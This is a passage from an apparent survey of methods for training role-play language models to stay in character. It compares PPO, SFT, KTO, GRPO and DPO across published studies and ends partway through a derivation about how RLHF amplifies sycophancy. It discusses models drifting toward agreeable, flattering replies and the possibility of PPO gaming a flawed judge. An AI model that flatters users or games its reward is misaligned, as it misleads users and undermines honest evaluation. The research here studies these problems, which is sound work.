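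Abdulhai and colleagues chose prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. They say that it matches human judgement most reliably and takes less computation. But in their own table, average agreement with human raters is about 84% for prompt-to-line and 91% for line-to-line, which doesn't support the first reason. The mechanic's slip is a better reason for choosing prompt-to-line consistency.

### Rewarding each turn

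The experiment covers three roles. In open-ended conversation, the simulator plays one of 100 people with a detailed life story and looks for common ground with a stranger. In education, it plays a student with one of 27 learning styles, such as a child who learns best from stories. Earlier researchers had found that a teacher model could talk a simulated student into preferring a style that was easier to teach. In the third role, it plays a patient with one of 100 profiles written by GPT-4o-mini, which vary in condition, coping habits and manner. Some patients are guarded or defensive, and others seek reassurance.

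The simulator holds a whole conversation with the fixed task agent, and the judge compares each of the simulator's lines with the profile. The verdict on each line becomes the reward for that turn. PPO then updates the simulator, treating each complete line as one action and the conversation before it as the state, and the cycle repeats with new conversations. If the judge scored only the whole conversation, one grateful line among the mechanic's nine curt ones would lower the score only slightly, and the drop would be hard to trace to that line. With a reward for every turn, the penalty applies directly to the grateful line.

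Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in this way and compared it with the untrained model, with SFT and with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). KTO learns from single replies labelled desirable or undesirable, rather than from pairs. It trains the model to give desirable replies a higher probability than a reference model does, and undesirable replies a lower one. In this experiment the labels were the judge's consistency scores, rounded to 0 or 1. KTO and PPO both started from the SFT model and used the judge's scores, but KTO trained on stored lines and PPO on lines the model had just written.

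### SFT, KTO and PPO compared

For the test, each model held new conversations of 10, 20, 40 and 60 lines. The scores are prompt-to-line consistency.

| Role | Lines | Untrained | SFT | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | All | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| | 10 | 0.488 | 0.980 | – | 0.980 |
| | 20 | 0.609 | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.980 |
| | 40 | 0.665 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
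| | 60 | 0.714 | 0.977 | 0.962 | 0.993 |
| Student | All | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| | 10 | 0.848 | 0.760 | 0.540 | 0.990 |
| | 20 | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.510 | 1.000 |
| | 40 | 0.823 | 0.903 | 0.497 | 0.997 |
| | 60 | 0.829 | 0.817 | 0.627 | 0.990 |
| Patient | All | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |
| | 10 | 0.738 | 0.673 | 0.580 | 0.953 |
| | 20 | 0.680 | 0.573 | 0.380 | 0.900 |
| | 40 | 0.638 | 0.473 | 0.225 | 0.884 |
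| | 60 | 0.571 | 0.523 | 0.170 | 0.877 |

PPO raised the untrained model's consistency score by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. The gain in open conversation is the largest but also the weakest evidence for reinforcement learning, because SFT did just as well there. PPO's main advantage was with patients, where SFT made the model less consistent than before training, while PPO cut the share of lines that contradicted the profile from about a third to a tenth.

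The evidence on drift is more mixed than Abdulhai and colleagues suggest when they write that SFT deteriorates in longer conversations and that PPO stays stable or improves. SFT deteriorated only for patients, and PPO's scores for patients also fell, from 0.953 to 0.877. Each score at a given length comes from about ten conversations, and SFT's scores for patients vary so much between conversations that chance could explain their decline from 10 to 60 lines. The gap between SFT and PPO for patients is too large and steady to be explained by chance.

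KTO used the same judge as PPO, yet by 60 lines its patients were in character in only 17% of their lines. One possible reason is that stored lines, like an author's scenes, do not contain the new model's own mistakes. Rounding the scores also discards information, and KTO might have done better with other settings.

The comparison puts SFT at a disadvantage because its training examples were poor. They came from conversations generated by Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, in which roughly a quarter of the patients' lines, on average, contradicted their profiles. A model trained to copy patients who recover too soon will learn to do the same. The experiment therefore doesn't show that SFT on a novelist's dialogue would fail in the same way.

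### How far to trust the scores

The main result for PPO is that it raised the score used as its reward, as measured by the same judge. This shows that PPO can optimise that score, but it is evidence that the simulated patients became more faithful only if the judge is accurate. Abdulhai and colleagues planned to compute all three measures for the trained models, but they report only prompt-to-line consistency.

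To check the judge, the researchers had people rate lines for consistency on a scale from 1 to 6 and counted ratings of 4 and above as consistent. In the paper's tables, the judge's verdicts matched the human ratings 80% of the time on average, and the raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55 between the judge and the raters and 0.30 among the raters. The paper's text gives different figures, with agreement of 77% and 69% and kappas of 0.40 and 0.06. By either set of figures, the judge predicts a rater's opinion about as well as another rater would, but the raters often disagreed about what consistency required.

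Only 30 of the 75 rated items came from the trained models, ten for each role. Abdulhai and colleagues say these ratings support the improvement, but they don't report separate scores for those 30 items.

Some of the judge's published verdicts are plainly wrong. One sample student likes to connect history, art and science, and links Zeus with Greek tragedy. The judge's output describes this line as fitting the student's learning style but gives the verdict YES, which its instructions define as a contradiction. The same error occurs on three of the student's five lines, so the conversation scores 0.4 despite having no apparent fault. Such errors lower the untrained model's score, and PPO could then raise it partly by training the model to use phrasings that the judge labels correctly.

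A deeper problem is that the judge scores each line without the surrounding conversation. If the mechanic says "You're right", she might be giving in to the user about the doctor or agreeing that most advice is worthless. The judge cannot distinguish the two, although agreeableness often shows in such short replies. It also cannot detect repetition across lines. One sample conversation gets a perfect score even though the speaker, a warm and socially committed student, thanks her partner twice for his interest in her story and brings up food's power to connect people in every line.

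The same arrangement penalises justified change. Henry, a 47-year-old construction manager, hides his frustration behind humour and tells the therapist that he is not there for "therapy-nonsense". After four guarded answers, he admits that he is afraid people will discover he is less put together than he pretends. The judge marks this line as inconsistent with his profile, though a therapist would probably call it progress. A judge that sees only the line cannot distinguish an admission that took the whole session from one made at the start. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward treats identity as fixed and may punish people for changing their minds.

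The trained patients show signs of such rigidity. GPT-4o-mini rated ten conversations from each role, and the patients scored 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness, compared with 72% for both in open conversation. Without ratings of the untrained model, it is unclear whether PPO caused the lower scores or whether patients are harder to play.

### Book characters and unfamiliar characters

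A later experiment avoided the problem of poor training examples. In Xu, Zhang and colleagues' comparison of self-distillation with other methods, the SFT and PPO models both trained mainly on CoSER's dialogue from novels, yet the SFT model still lost more consistency over 60 turns than the PPO model. The result is more convincing because the researchers were promoting self-distillation and had no motive to favor reinforcement learning.

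Their study also uses SocialBench, which tests a model with questions about its character's knowledge and style. The score is the share of correct answers, so it does not depend on a judge's opinion. The SFT model got 59.4% right and the PPO model 65.5%. The gain is modest, but reward hacking can't easily explain it, because PPO's reward did not include these questions.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues then tested the models on characters absent from training. On a five-point scale, PPO scored 3.25 and SFT 2.93 for new characters from familiar genres. For characters from new genres, they scored 3.10 and 2.84. PPO kept its lead, but its score dropped more than SFT's, by 0.29 points compared with 0.17 in the new genres. Some of what the model learned from the reward was evidently specific to the training characters. Abdulhai and colleagues could not have seen this, because they tested on existing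 personas. PPO also took much longer, at 38.5 hours on eight processors compared with 4.2 hours for SFT.

### RPGBench and R-EMI

Li, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory*, examine unfamiliar conditions more systematically. Their benchmark, RPGBench, has about 17,000 samples, each with a user, a character, a conversation and a reference reply. Models train on English-speaking users, real people as characters and conversations of four turns. The tests then change one of these at a time:

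- In a user shift, the user has a German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese or Korean background and language.
- In a character shift, the character is fictional and comes from literature, film, theatre or games.
- In a dialogue shift, the conversation is a recombination of familiar material. It either has eight turns stitched together from two shorter conversations, or ends in a question with a word or phrase changed so that it needs a different answer.

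Li and colleagues score replies by reasoning-based effective mutual information (R-EMI). Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing, here the user, character and conversation, helps predict another, here the reply. To estimate it, a separate language model calculates each reply's probability after its own conversation and its average probability after all the conversations in the set. "That sounds lovely" adds almost nothing to the estimate because it is about equally probable after any of them. The mechanic's remark about the bilge pump adds a lot, since it is far more probable after her profile than after anyone else's.

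R-EMI is this quantity for the model's replies minus its value for the reference replies. A score of zero means the model's replies are as closely tied to their context as the references are, and a negative score means they are less closely tied. "Reasoning-based" refers to an extra step, in which another model writes notes on what a fitting reply should contain before the probabilities are calculated. R-EMI correlated strongly with the verdicts of three language-model judges when it used these notes, but only weakly without them.

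The measure detects generic replies well but is less suited to detecting pleasant ones, because a mechanic character whose manner has softened might still score well if he mentions the bilge pump while thanking the user.

Li and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far R-EMI can fall when the users, characters and conversations in the test data differ from those in training. The limit rises as the differences grow. User shifts carried the highest risk, particularly the shift to Chinese-speaking users, whose conversations also differ in topics and requests. The limit is a calculated worst case, and they concede that it is not very tight.

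### What reinforcement learning added

In the main comparison, GRPO after SFT was the only method that consistently lowered this worst-case risk, though it did so in most conditions, not all. The R-EMI scores, averaged over the familiar test set and all eleven shifted ones, show how large the benefit was.

| Training | Average, Qwen3-4B | Average, Llama 3 8B | Eight turns, Qwen3-4B | Eight turns, Llama 3 8B |
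|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −0.057 | −0.093 | −0.049 | −0.081 |
| SFT, then GRPO | −0.041 | −0.087 | −0.057 | −0.101 |
| SFT on reasoning traces | −0.113 | −0.107 | −0.145 | −0.105 |
| SFT on reasoning traces, then GRPO | −0.183 | −0.218 | −0.175 | −0.218 |
| Jointly trained reasoning and replies | −0.026 | −0.058 | −0.066 | −0.044 |

GRPO beat SFT on average for both models, and in seven of the eight comparisons involving fictional characters. The margins are small, and Li and colleagues give no error bars. On the eight-turn conversations, GRPO did slightly worse than SFT with both models. This doesn't support the results on long conversations, but it doesn't refute them either, because eight turns are far fewer than 60.

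Training on reasoning traces, in which a much larger model wrote out its thinking before each reply, did worse than plain SFT, and adding GRPO made the results even worse. Reasoning helped only in Li and colleagues' own variant (the last row of the table), which is based on a method that rewards a thought when it makes the reference reply more probable. Gandhi and colleagues' latent-variable training uses the same principle.

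An appendix explains the reward for GRPO. A copy of the model from before SFT reads the user's details, the profile, the conversation, the reference reply and the candidate reply. The prompt tells it to treat the reference as a 100% match with the user and the character, and asks what percentage the candidate matches. The reward is the probability that it would answer "100%":

$$r(y) = \pi_{\text{base}}(\text{“100\%”} \mid x,\; y_{\text{ref}},\; y)$$

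This is an unusual judge's score because the model never writes out a verdict. Li and colleagues also used the reward to pick the best of five replies from the SFT model, then ran SFT on the chosen replies. That did much worse than ordinary SFT, with averages of −0.722 for Qwen and −0.233 for Llama. As with KTO, a reward that helped in reinforcement learning did harm in another procedure.

### Success here and failure on everyday dialogue

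Li and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of Gandhi and colleagues, whose judge-trained models became long-winded and over-accommodating and never won a comparison with a real reply. Both studies used GRPO and rewarded resemblance to a reference reply, but they differ in several other ways that allow both results to hold.

Gandhi and colleagues' reward favoured longer replies, whereas Li and colleagues' reward is based on an overall match, which padding may reduce.

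The two studies also started from different models. Gandhi and colleagues applied GRPO directly to a model with assistant training, whereas Li and colleagues took models that had only been pretrained and taught them role-play by SFT before applying GRPO. Li and colleagues' models therefore had no trained-in politeness except what they learned from the SFT examples. This helps explain GRPO's success, but it also means that the study provides little evidence on whether GRPO can overcome default assistant behavior. Abdulhai and colleagues' results for patients are better evidence on that point because their model had assistant training.

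The difference in outcome measures may matter most. Gandhi and colleagues measured success against the human lines in DailyDialog. Li and colleagues took only ideas from DailyDialog and had a language model rewrite them as role-play, so their reference replies were written by a language model. The published examples are fluent, considerate and several sentences long. In one, a pianist who hears about a user's plan for a travel blog begins "That's a beautiful idea" and then gives encouraging advice. A model that drifted towards this style would move away from the human lines and closer to Li and colleagues' references, so the same change could count as failure in one study and success in the other. If a language model had written the mechanic's reference reply in this style, GRPO could have raised the mechanic's score by making her kinder.

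## The case for learning from pairs of better and worse replies

When a reference reply is too kind for the character, nothing in the training data marks the kindness as a mistake. A preference pair can mark it by pairing a curt reply with a softened one, for the same profile and conversation, and labeling the softened one as worse.

DPO, which trains on such pairs, is also simpler to run than PPO or GRPO. *PersonaArena* (2026), which tests and trains role-play models using simulated conversations, uses DPO partly for this reason.

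### The DPO loss

Write *y_w* for the preferred reply, *y_l* for the rejected one, π_θ for the model in training and π_ref for the frozen copy from before training. Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, a method for giving chatbots a chosen personality, state the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

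The log-ratio Δ measures how far a reply's probability has moved since training began. It starts at 0, and a value of +2 means the reply has become about 7.4 times as probable. The function σ turns the gap between the two log-ratios into a probability, as the Bradley-Terry formula does with reward scores. The constant β scales the gap, so with a small β the model has to move further from the frozen copy before the loss falls much.

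Suppose β is 0.1, the curt reply has a log-ratio of +2, and the softened reply has a log-ratio of −1. The gap is 3, so the scaled margin is 0.3, and σ(0.3) is about 0.574. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.574, about 0.554, down from 0.693 at the start of training.

If a labeller preferred the softened reply instead, the same log-ratios would give a margin of −0.3 and a loss of about 0.854. Training would then make the softened reply more probable and the curt one less probable. The update would be about a third stronger than in the first case, because the log-ratios currently favour the curt reply. The formula is the same in both cases, so DPO can make a character more or less agreeable depending on which replies are labelled as better.

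The loss also depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the curt reply and −4 for the softened one give the same loss of 0.554, although the curt reply now has only 37% of its original probability. The lost probability has gone to replies outside the pair, which nobody has compared with any other reply. *ACTOR* adds an SFT term on the preferred reply because DPO alone might widen the gap without making the faithful reply more likely.

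### When both replies sound right

A pair is most useful when the two replies have a lot in common. *ArcANE* tests whether a model plays a character correctly at different points in a novel. In one scenario, a former bully asks Harry Potter for help ten years later. Early in the series Harry would refuse, in the middle he would hesitate, and by the end he would agree. All three answers can sound like Harry, and they differ mainly in how forgiving he is.

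The researchers first trained Qwen3-32B by SFT on the right answer for each point in the story. They then applied DPO, with an answer from another point as the rejected reply. On a 100-point scale, a judge gave the untrained model 50.0, the SFT model 57.3 and the DPO model 60.2. The DPO model did better than the SFT model in newly invented situations but worse on scenes from the novels.

*ArcANE* suggests that DPO's gain comes from comparing replies. SFT trains only on target replies, so the features a character's replies share can dominate training. In a DPO pair, those features largely cancel out, leaving the change in attitude. Some of the gain may come from extra training, because the DPO model had also been through SFT. But playing the mechanic requires this kind of distinction, since a softened reply can still sound like her.

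### Who decides which reply is better

People can rank the replies, but they need to understand each character well and often interpret the same character differently, as Ji, Lian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Persona Consistency for LLMs' Role-Playing using Persona-Aware Contrastive Learning*. That makes large data sets expensive and their labels inconsistent.

Many developers therefore rank replies by automatic scores. *DynSess* (2026) had two models, drawn from a pool of five that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each continue the same conversation with a simulated user for ten turns. It labeled the higher-scoring segment preferred and the other rejected, then started the next round from the preferred segment. This produced 6,000 pairs. Comparing whole segments could catch a character changing over several turns, such as a curt mechanic who is grateful by the eighth,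 but the label doesn't show which line went wrong.

Cho and colleagues ask their judge for two separate assessments. They describe personality by the Big Five traits that psychologists use (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), each from 0 to 100. The model writes five replies. The judge rates the naturalness of each, ν, and estimates the personality it expresses, **b̂**. The score subtracts the distance from the target personality **b**:

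$$r(y) = \nu(y) - \lambda\,\text{RMSE}\big(\hat{\mathbf{b}}(y),\, \mathbf{b}\big)$$

The best and worst of the five replies form a pair. RMSE is the root-mean-square error across the five traits, and λ is 1 in the experiments. Suppose the mechanic's target for agreeableness is 10, and the judge rates the curt reply 15 and the softened one 80, with no error on the other traits. The RMSEs are about 2 and 31. If the judge rates the softened reply 85 for naturalness and the curt one 70, subtracting the RMSEs still leaves the curt reply ahead, 68 to 54. Averaging over five traits reduces the 70-point error in agreeableness to 31, so a judge who found the softened reply 30 points more natural would reverse the label.

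Cho and colleagues use DPO mainly to restore naturalness after an earlier stage has trained in the personality, and they include the distance term to keep DPO from erasing that personality. In their human evaluation, raters identified which of two speakers had more of a trait 78.7% of the time with their method and 73.3% of the time with a prompted model. The prompted dialogues scored higher on naturalness, at 74.4 against 67.8. These figures combine all five traits, so they don't show how well the method produces a disagreeable speaker.

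A third approach needs no ranking, because one reply comes from a model that has the character description and the other from a model that doesn't. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave a larger model about ten first-person statements describing a persona and used its answers as the preferred replies. The smaller model in training answered the same prompts without the statements, and its answers were the rejected replies. They used the same method for sarcastic, sycophantic and malicious assistants, among others, changing only the description.

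To test the result, the researchers asked each trained model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without naming it, then had a judge identify the trait. The malicious version of Llama 3.1 8B became more inclined to be argumentative and less inclined to be remorseful. Its training had also included SFT on the model's own descriptions of itself and conversations with itself, so the change can't be attributed to DPO alone. The personas also replace the assistant's usual manner, whereas a role-play model has to follow whatever profile it is given.

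### Persona-aware contrastive learning

In Maiya and colleagues' pairs, the two replies come from different models, so DPO may also teach the smaller model to write like the larger one. Ji and colleagues avoid this by having one model write both. Their method has five steps:

1. A prompt gives the model a profile and a conversation, and tells it to ask and answer five questions before replying. For Chen Jinmo, a fishmonger and assassin, these include who is speaking to him, what he feels towards that man and how he would respond.
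2. Small models often can't follow this format, so they first go through SFT on 1,000 examples written by a GPT model.
3. The model responds to the prompt twice, once with the profile and once with the profile left blank.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the response written with the profile. Both responses are scored as answers to the full prompt, profile included.
5. After each pass through the data, the updated model writes new pairs.

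If *P* is the profile and *C* the conversation, the pair is

$$y^{+} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid P, C), \qquad y^{-} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \varnothing, C)$$

With a blank profile, the model would probably answer the mechanic's visitor in its default assistant style. The method can therefore generate this softened reply and mark it as the worse one without asking anyone which reply they prefer.

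Ji and colleagues tested the method on CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark with 77 characters, where a trained reward model gives scores out of 5.

| Measure | Baichuan2-7B, prompted | Baichuan2-7B, SFT | Baichuan2-7B, contrastive | Qwen-7B, prompted | Qwen-7B, SFT | Qwen-7B, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character consistency (average) | 2.700 | 2.742 | 2.799 | 2.540 | 2.551 | 2.616 |
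| Habitual way of speaking | 3.081 | 2.967 | 3.018 | 2.780 | 2.582 | 2.641 |
| Behaviour and gestures | 2.840 | 2.511 | 2.454 | 2.605 | 2.225 | 2.144 |
| Empathy | 2.964 | 3.106 | 3.171 | 2.838 | 2.918 | 3.068 |
| Communication skills | 2.710 | 2.841 | 3.099 | 2.791 | 2.935 | 3.186 |

Average consistency was a little higher than with SFT. The contrastive stage contributed to this, since the average fell to 2.712 for Baichuan and 2.556 for Qwen without it. But the whole gain over prompting came from the three measures of the character's knowledge. On the two measures of how the character speaks and behaves, both trained models scored lower than the prompted ones.

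Meanwhile, empathy and communication skills improved. CharacterEval defines empathy as making a character appear warmer, and communication skills as the emotional intelligence that makes a character likeable. It applies these standards to every character, so the mechanic would lose marks even if played perfectly. The averages don't show whether the added warmth suited the characters, but they do show that using blank-profile replies as the rejected examples didn't reduce warmth. Features shared by both replies cancel out, which helped in *ArcANE* but may be a weakness here. If the model thanks the visitor both with and without the profile, training on that pair does little to discourage the thanks.

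Human evaluators compared each contrastive model with its untrained version 500 times. They preferred the contrastive version of Qwen by 303 to 60 and that of Baichuan by 262 to 195; the rest were ties. The evaluators were researchers and interns at the company involved in the research, and they didn't compare the method with SFT.

### Low agreeableness in BIG5-CHAT

An earlier experiment made disagreeableness an explicit target. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, trained text generators on 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with the posters' Big Five scores. They used these generators to steer a larger model as it wrote replies for 10,000 social scenarios. For each trait, they produced two replies to the same opening line, one high in the trait and one low in it.

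In one scenario, Sharif tells Karis that he is glad he could help and asks how she feels. The highly agreeable Karis calls him an amazing friend. The disagreeable Karis answers, "Save it, Sharif. I don't need your sympathy or your help," and then accuses him of trying to get on her good side. The mechanic would not go that far, but the contrast between the two replies is much the same.

SFT trained on the reply that matched the requested trait level, and DPO also used the opposite reply as the rejected one. The prompt determines which reply is better, so a request for high agreeableness reverses the labels, as in the worked example. The table shows agreeableness scores, from 1 to 5, on two personality questionnaires, the BFI and the IPIP-NEO. In every column except the first, the models were asked for low agreeableness, so lower scores are better.

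| Questionnaire and model | No personality given | Prompt | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI, Llama 3 8B | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| BFI, Llama 3 70B | 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| IPIP-NEO, Llama 3 8B | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| IPIP-NEO, Llama 3 70B | 4.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The smaller model became most disagreeable with DPO. The larger one was about as disagreeable with a one-sentence prompt as with either kind of training, even though it started out much more agreeable. Across all five traits, Li, Liu and colleagues found no substantial difference between SFT and DPO, but the side effects differed. On reasoning tests, the larger model trained for low agreeableness averaged 57.2 after SFT and 51.3 after DPO.

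A model could rate itself as rude on a questionnaire and still be charming in conversation. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) found such a gap in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, where they compared the same methods using other training data. SFT and DPO did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but poorly when models had to describe what they would do in a situation, or when a classifier assessed their writing style. The researchers use extraversion as their detailed example and report consistent trends for the other traits. Prompting worked better overall.

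DPO did particularly badly at conveying emotions. Llama 3.1 8B expressed the intended emotion in 57.8% of open-ended answers after DPO, 73.5% after SFT and 87.3% when the prompt included examples. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also describe DPO training as unstable and the effects of additional steps as unpredictable. They didn't repeat the BIG5-CHAT experiment exactly, but their results make BIG5-CHAT's questionnaire scores weaker evidence of how a character would talk.

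Prompts can also change how models treat one another. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) reports that prompting models to be unkind, cold and harsh had large effects, while prompting them to be kinder had little effect. A developer who only needs a character to be hostile briefly may not need DPO. The case for training is stronger for small models, which in BIG5-CHAT had more trouble following the prompt.

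### Rewriting lines in a character's voice

*Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (Zhu, 2026) isolates the character's voice from the rest of the conversation. The model, Qwen3-1.7B, rewrites a neutral Chinese sentence as one of eight characters would say it. It first learns through SFT to plan the change in style and then make it. DPO follows because the model sometimes plans well but still writes a bland sentence. The SFT model generates the rejected replies from a prompt that leaves out the character's typical words and punctuation.

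| System | Persona score from a judge (1–5) | Similarity to original meaning (0–1) | Naturalness rated by people (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu's SFT stage | 2.792 | 0.897 | – |
| Zhu's SFT stage, then DPO | 3.142 | 0.878 | 2.83 |
| Plain SFT | 3.799 | 0.883 | 2.60 |
| GLM-4.7, prompted | 4.918 | 0.614 | 3.02 |

DPO raised the persona score by 12.5%, but a plain SFT model without the planning stage scored higher still. Zhu suggests that planning makes the replies sound deliberate, whereas plain SFT picks up a character's manner more spontaneously. Human raters, however, scored the DPO model above plain SFT on both naturalness and usability. The study therefore supports adding DPO to Zhu's system, but doesn't show whether the whole system portrays characters better than plain SFT.

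GLM-4.7, a much larger model that Zhu only prompted, got the highest persona score, partly by overloading its replies with character markers. For example, Zhongli, a character from the game *Genshin Impact*, was supposed to say that he had no special plans for the weekend and would keep training, but GLM-4.7 had him talk about alchemy and a contract with his homeland. DPO pairs built from the judge's scores would train a model to overuse character markers too.

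Zhu also found that the model can learn the wrong difference between two replies. In ordinary DPO, each reply came with its own written plan, and the model soon told every pair apart, but its rewrites were no better than those from the SFT stage. Zhu attributes this to differences between the plans. When both replies in a pair shared a plan, only the finished sentences differed, and the style score improved. Ji and colleagues' pairs may have the same problem, because the questions and answers written with a profile differ from those written without one. Some of the training signal may have gone into the model's notes about the character instead of her reply.

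Even with shared plans, the preferred replies' log-ratios fell during training, which is the problem *ACTOR* warns about. Zhu attributes the drop to the close similarity between the replies in each pair, though that similarity also makes the pairs informative.

### Old pairs and borrowed preferences

A stored pair corrects a mistake that some model made when the pair was written. The rejected segments in *DynSess* come from commercial models, whose faults may differ from those of the model in training. Pairs that reject lavish thanks might do little if the model's mechanic instead tends to say "Suppose you're right" and give in. The model's habits also change during training. Ji and colleagues deal with this by generating new pairs after each pass, whereas Cho and colleagues collect replies from their own model once and keep the pairs fixed.

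Reinforcement learning scores new replies throughout training, and some evidence suggests that this helps. In Xu, Zhang and colleagues' comparison, it scored higher than DPO after SFT. *ArcANE* continued training its DPO model with GRPO, which raised the model's score from 60.2 to 68.2 and recovered what DPO had lost on scenes from the novels. One judge supplied the reward and a different judge gave the final scores, so reward hacking is a less likely explanation for the gain.

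DPO also has no standard of fidelity apart from its labels. If a judge or reward model ranks the pairs, DPO teaches the model that scorer's preferences. The same would be true of pairs built from the scores of ChARM, a reward model for role-play. Pairs of replies written with and without a profile don't need a scorer, but they assume that the model plays the character well enough when it has the profile. If its best attempt at the mechanic is "That's kind of you, but I'm fine", DPO will teach it to refuse politely. A novelist's line could be the preferred reply instead, with the model's answer without the profile as the rejected one. But the model might then learn to tell the two apart by their prose style, and learn nothing about how the mechanic takes advice.

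## The case that preference training makes characters agreeable again

Both DPO and reinforcement learning pass on the preferences of the people or models that judge the replies. Human raters somewhat favour replies that agree with the user, and so do many reward models trained on their choices. Training then makes replies with slightly higher scores much more likely. If the same raters or models decide whether the mechanic is in character, they may give agreeable replies higher fidelity scores, and training will amplify that bias.

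### What raters rewarded

The claim about raters comes largely from Sharma, Tong and colleagues' *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of assistant replies from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic data set in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply in each pair. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to the crowdworkers' choices.

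Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply crowdworkers preferred, though an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more. Their bias towards agreement was small, as no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. They also rewarded truthfulness.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. For each one, the model scored two replies to a user who had stated the misconception, one that agreed persuasively and one that corrected the user. The agreeing reply scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. The agreeing replies were unusually strong because the researchers had picked each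 one from 4,096 attempts using a reward model's scores. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The result for bare corrections is more worrying for the mechanic, because her curt reply also contradicts the user without giving much reason. A patient explanation might win over a rater, but it would be out of character.

### Whether people still prefer agreement

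Newer work finds a weaker and less uniform preference. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues had a language model grade replies from three data sets on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The data sets were HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose between replies; Chatbot Arena, in which users of a public website compared two models' answers; and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries and is meant to capture diverse values.

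| Data set | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (more minus less) | Gap when the user makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall gap comes from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore reject the simple explanation that annotators generally like flattery. The last column shows how much the preference for agreement varies with the raters and their task. Chatbot Arena's users clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it.

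Experiments with live conversations show a stronger preference. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people discuss personal matters with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone, so the result concerns agreement more than warmth. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports a clear preference for unconditional validation.

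In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People rated the version told to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, which gives developers of blunt characters reason to worry. But the two sycophantic versions did no better than the model without special instructions, which was already quite agreeable. Extra flattery seems to add little approval when a model is already accommodating, but making it less accommodating lowers approval. Naveed and Fain did not separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of the model's tone.

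### From a small advantage to a large one

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how training could enlarge such a preference. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the use of a reward model trained on people's choices. Their analysis begins with the usual training objective, which balances the reward *r* against a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref:

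$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and positive otherwise. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the reward pull the model further. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this weight.)

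To find the model that maximises *J*, define a candidate π\* that multiplies each reply's original probability by an exponential of its reward. The constant *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives *r* = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log *Z*. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

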